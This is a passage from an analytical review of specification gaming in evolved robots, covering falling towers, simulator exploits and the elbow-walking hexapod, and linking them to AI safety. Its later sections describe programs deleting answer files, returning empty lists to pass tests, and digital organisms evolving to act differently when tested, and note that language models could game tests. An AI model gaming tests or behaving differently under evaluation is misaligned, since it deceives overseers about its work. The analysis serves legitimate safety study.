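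The other well-known source is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, started in April 2018. Anyone can submit a case through a form. A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, 14 of which list the collection as their author or source. At least six entries concern a search that could change a robot's body. Five of those come from the collection, and the sixth is Ha's tall walker.

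The evidence in the spreadsheet varies widely in quality. Some entries cite research papers, while others cite a tweet, a video or a forum comment. Even a cited paper may not describe the exploit. The entries on twitching and clapping creatures give Sims's 1994 paper as the original source, but the paper's discussion of the simulator contains only a general warning about energy leaks. The entry on robots that sank into the floor cites the 2013 paper by Cheney and colleagues, whose methods section doesn't mention the exploit.

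### The bodies in one table

The table lists the main cases in which a fitness measure or a simulator error shaped the body. A dash means the researchers reported no fix.

| Experiment | Fitness measure | Body that evolved | Fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, walkers | Average ground speed | Tall, rigid tower | Falling counts as travel | Bodies settle before scoring |
| Sims, cube contest | Closeness to the cube, relative to the rival | Tall body that falls onto the cube | Height gives reach | Settling and a sloped starting zone |
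| Krcah, first measure | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Tall, static tower | Standing height counts as jumping | Track the block that starts lowest |
| Krcah, second measure | Greatest height of that block | Long pole with a heavy head | A somersault lifts the foot | — |
| Ha | Reward for progress along a course | Extremely tall two-legged walker | No upper limit on leg length | Limit of 75 per cent on each change |
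| Strgar and colleagues | Furthest forward movement in 4 seconds | Leaning tower | Falling counts as travel | — |
| Cheney and colleagues, no-cost runs | Distance | More voxels than with a cost | Material is free | Penalty term |
| Rebolledo and colleagues | Speed and remaining charge, as separate objectives | Bricks without joints | Standing still saves charge | — |
| Sims, swimmers | Swimming speed | Small parts that twitch | Errors in calculating fast motion | Correction to the simulator |
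| Sims, jumpers | Height of the jump | Parts whose corners can knock together | Collision error | Correction to the simulator |
| Cheney's few-voxel robots | Distance | A handful of vibrating voxels | Time steps too long | More damping, a minimum size and a new time-step rule |
| Mouret and Clune | Distance in 10 seconds | Sheet one voxel thick | Quirk in the simulator | — |

The no-cost robots are the doubtful entry, since they really did travel. Some cases are also better documented than others. Sims wrote about falling creatures in 1994, and the rows for Ha, Strgar and colleagues, and Mouret and Clune come from the papers on those experiments. The twitching swimmers, the jumpers and the few-voxel robots rest mainly on accounts the researchers gave years later.

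### When only the controller evolved

Many famous cases don't belong in the table because the robot's body never changed. In NERO, a video game in which robots evolve while people play, players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

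That recovery was possible because the robots still had bodies that could walk. A population of towers has no legs, so after Sims changed the scoring, evolution had to produce a new kind of body as well as a new way of moving. Gaming that shapes the body is therefore probably harder to undo than gaming that changes only movement, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

Researchers can also discover a fault because evolution does badly, as happened in 1996. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make a simulated robot arm reach a point in the air. After a change to the simulator, the runs took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that its main motor was switched off. The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round, and it repeated this until it reached the point.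 A researcher who looked only at final scores might not have noticed that the motor was off, because the arm did complete the task.

### Why the stories can't give a rate

Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their anecdotes that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well be true, but the anecdotes alone can't establish it. Suppose researchers have run 5,000 projects. There would be 50 stories if gaming occurred in 1 per cent of the projects and every case became a story, but also if gaming occurred in half of them and only one case in 50 became a story.

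The organisers asked for surprising cases and kept roughly the best third of what they received. Nobody reported a population that simply learned to walk, so the collection makes specification gaming seem more common than it is.

Other pressures, however, keep cases from being reported. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that experimenters usually meet gaming while still setting up an experiment, then change the fitness measure and carry on until the experiment works. The early attempts look like the experimenter's own failures, so papers often omit them. The collection adds that journals expect a report of the final, successful experiment, and that surprise is too subjective to fit easily into such a report.

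Some cases must also go unnoticed. In the University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a supervisor describes a student who was evolving soft robots. The student sent a graph of the best score in each generation, which rose from a low value and levelled off, as expected. The supervisor knew that the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the best robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the simulated physics. The supervisor doesn't say whether the robot's body or its controller was responsible. The graph alone could have gone into a paper without raising suspicion, and nobody knows how many published graphs result from similar bugs.

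The stories are also less independent than they look. The falling tower appears in the collection, in Krakovna's spreadsheet and on a popular blog, but the spreadsheet credits the collection for that entry, and the blog post summarizes the collection. All three accounts go back to what Sims saw in the early 1990s.

The people who ran the experiments wrote or approved these accounts, and there is video of several creatures, including Sims's and Krcah's. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the bodies existed and moved as described, but how often such cases occur is still unknown.

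### The tower that grew in the telling

In his 1994 paper, Sims says only that it "can be necessary" to stop creatures from gaining speed by falling over. That remark and the fuller account in the collection both describe one person's early experiments.

A month after the preprint, AI Weirdness' *When algorithms surprise us* (2018) retold the story for a general audience. In this version, a single robot "assembled itself" into a tower and fell over. The post leaves out the population, the generations and the selection, so the robot seems to have come up with the idea itself. It also changes Krcah's first measure of jumping from the height of the centre of gravity to the height of the tallest block. That makes the mistake look sillier than it was, because the centre of gravity does rise when a body jumps.

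A year later, the same blog, AI Weirdness, made a stronger claim. The earlier post had described building a tower and falling over as something researchers sometimes have to prevent. In *Learning to hack like a faulty AI* (2019), the blog's author, Janelle Shane, writes that AI "tends to do pretty much the same thing every time", which is to build a tower and fall over. Physics World's *Artificial stupidity*, a review of Shane's book, calls an AI that has to evolve a way of moving "extremely likely to cheat".

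The task changed as well. Sims scored speed, but in the review a robot must get from A to B and grows as tall as the distance between them. Sims measured the centre of mass, which moves only half the tower's height when the tower falls, whereas in the review only the top has to reach B. The review's version has some basis in a real case, since Ha's two-legged walker finished its course by falling over at the exit, though only after Ha had removed the usual limits.

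Shane's second post also describes a physical test of the idea. At a workshop, her team had to use four weak motors and craft materials to build a robot that could cross a finish line one metre away on carpet. They built a tower and let it fall towards the line, but it landed an inch short. The winning robot waddled across on four foam flippers. The race is not evidence about evolution, because people designed both machines, but it is a reminder that the trick works only if the tower is tall enough.

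### What holds up without the anecdotes

Some of the claims in the table no longer rest mainly on anecdotes. The controlled comparison of penalties for material in 2013 shows that changing the fitness measure changed the bodies. Kriegman and colleagues reported how many of their runs produced rollers. Rolling isn't gaming, but the collections lack counts of this kind.

The closest thing to a rate for simulator errors is the 0.20 per cent of robots that Strgar and colleagues filtered out, but that figure applies to one simulator and leaves out any exploits the filter missed.

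Towers have a different kind of support, because they recur in systems that share little code and few physical assumptions. They appeared among Sims's rigid blocks, in Krcah's different simulator, in Ha's work with reinforcement learning, and among the two-dimensional spring robots that Strgar and colleagues described in 2024. A fault in a single simulator can't explain why towers have recurred over thirty years. The simple mechanics of a falling rod predict the same result in all of these systems.

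Later researchers knew about the earlier towers, which may have made them quicker to notice and report their own. But this familiarity doesn't explain why the towers evolved. If anything, it should have led to fewer of them, since Sims had published a remedy in 1994.

There is good evidence that a measure of short-term movement can produce towers and that not penalizing extra material can lead to larger bodies, but little evidence of how often either happens in an ordinary project.

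### Inventive search or careless designer?

Lehman and colleagues present their cases as evidence that evolution is creative, using a standard definition of creative as both original and effective. Sims's tower was original to him. Whether it was also effective, and therefore creative, depends on which goal counts, because it was very good at raising average ground speed but useless for walking.

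Another explanation is that the designers were careless. Anyone who had worked through a few lines of school physics beforehand would have foreseen the tower. The same goes for the problems caused by free energy or free material. Rebolledo and colleagues note that most studies in evolutionary robotics ignore energy use entirely, so most fitness measures permit robots to waste it.

In one exchange in the collection, the physicists whose search had put every carbon atom in the same place asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics. The computer scientists asked in return why the physicists' model had not caught that case.

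Carelessness explains some of the cases but not Krcah's. He designed his second measure to exclude towers, but the bodies that evolved under it were even taller. Sims also took precautions against falling in his cube contest, but they didn't fully work. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still get comical results when they try a new simulation. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was easy to predict.

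Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They expected a well-known solution, in which each light sensor drives the opposite wheel, but many robots spun towards the light. When the researchers investigated why, they found that a huge range of genomes produced spinning, while the well-known solution needed a delicate balance and took up a tiny part of the search space. Spinning also worked at higher speeds and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

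The same reasoning applies to the towers. There are many ways to be tall and unstable and few ways to walk, so a random search finds a tall, unstable body much sooner. It is generous to call this "creative", but calling it "careless" is harsh and suggests that a more careful designer would be safe. Krcah's second measure is good evidence against that.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

The hardest case to classify comes from a six-legged robot designed by Antoine Cully and colleagues. They wanted it to cope with damage, such as a broken leg, by choosing from a large stock of gaits. They built this stock in simulation with MAP-Elites, which searched for the fastest gait for every combination of six traits. Each trait was the share of time that one of the feet touched the ground.

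One combination required each of the six feet to touch the ground 0 per cent of the time. The team assumed that no gait could do this, but the program found one. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. Its feet were on the ground at the start, but the program excluded the first few tenths of a second to measure only the settled gait.

The elbow-walker met the literal specification in a way the team had not expected. It looks like gaming under the two conditions of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, which are a high score and an action the developers did not intend. It probably isn't gaming under the definition that Krakovna and colleagues use, because it achieves the intended outcome. The team wanted many different ways of walking, and one that needs no feet could be very useful to a robot with broken feet. The collection counts it as a valid solution,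 and Krakovna's spreadsheet has no entry for it.

The spreadsheet does list a robot arm that, like the elbow-walker, seems to have got around a restriction by using its body in an unexpected way. Researchers had disabled its gripper, expecting the arm to push a small box around clumsily. Instead, the program made the arm hit the box so that the impact forced the fingers apart, and the arm then held the box firmly. Yet the collection lists the case under unintended debugging, because the arm undid what the experimenters were trying to study.

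The same movement would have been a success if the researchers had wanted an arm that could keep working with a broken gripper. The elbow gait would have been a failure if Cully's robot had been carrying a camera on its back, because it would have crushed the camera. The motion, the physics and the score would not change in either case, so whether the result counts as an ingenious solution or a failure depends only on the designer's purpose.

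Some cases are still more arguable than others. A robot that walks on its elbows could be useful, but it is hard to think of a use for a walking robot that falls over once and stays down. A designer can also settle much of the argument in advance by writing down what the robot is for, then testing the winner on that in a trial not used for selection.

### From evolved bodies to trained AI

Writers on AI safety use these stories to argue about systems that learn. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, for developers of learning algorithms, gaming is in one sense a good sign, since the algorithm has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given, and the fault is in the objective. They argue that a small mistake in the objective becomes more serious with a stronger algorithm, which can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. They conclude that gaming will probably become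 a harder problem as AI improves, unless people also get better at specifying what they want.

Evolved robots only partly support this argument. The towers evolved by Strgar and colleagues show that a very large search, even with training for every robot, does not protect against a measure that rewards falling. But nobody has taken one flawed measure, varied the power of the search, and counted the gamed bodies.

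A stronger search can also lead to better bodies. This happened when Cheney and colleagues improved their search by protecting new bodies, because distance was a good enough measure. Whether a stronger search helps or harms therefore depends on which bodies score highest. This fits the argument but makes it less general than it sounds.

Krakovna and colleagues treat simulator bugs as false assumptions by the designers, and they expect the same problem in the real world. In their example, the designers of a program that manages real traffic may assume that the routing software has no security holes, but a capable enough program might find one and use it.

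Lehman argues that people in evolutionary robotics can deal with gaming by trial and error because in simulation each error only wastes time. The simulated worlds also contain little besides the robot and its task, so there is nothing valuable to break. A robot that learns in an office full of people has neither protection. Lehman's example is a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans and starts making messes so that it can clean them up.

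Lehman leaves open whether evolution and mainstream machine learning raise the same safety problems. Evolutionary methods don't follow a gradient (a calculated direction of improvement), and some have no explicit objective. But gaming is clearly not limited to evolution. Most of Krakovna's 62 cases come from outside the collection, and many involve reinforcement learning. In one from 1998, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

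A bigger difference is that the towers evolved without any understanding of the test. Random changes made them tall, and they were selected because they scored well on the fitness measure. A language model that repairs software can often read the tests its program has to pass, and may be able to work out how to pass them without repairing the software. The towers show that gaming doesn't require understanding the test. Because no understanding was involved, they can't show what a system will do when it does understand its test, or whether it will hide what it has done.

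One story in the collection narrows this gap a little. Charles Ofria was evolving digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop their copying speed from improving. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

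Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

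Ofria's organisms behaved differently under test without any foresight, because selection removed the ones that didn't. A trained system could presumably acquire such behaviour in the same way, so an evaluator can't assume that a system must be able to plan in order to look safe under test and act unsafely later. The comparison has limits, because the organisms could respond to inputs, whereas a tower falls the same way whether or not anyone is scoring it.

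The cases in the collection that most resemble current AI involve software, not robots. GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty software, with the number of passed tests as its fitness measure. When used to fix a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, one of the evolved programs deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all the others got perfect scores. When the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg evolved programs that slept forever.

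Language models now do this kind of work and could exploit the same weak tests. Finding out whether they do, and how often, requires experiments on the models themselves, such as the work on reasoning models by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Bad results may also be harder to spot with language models than in robotics. According to the University of Tsukuba post, it is usually easy to see that a virtual robot has gone wrong, but the same failure can occur in problems where there is no video to watch.
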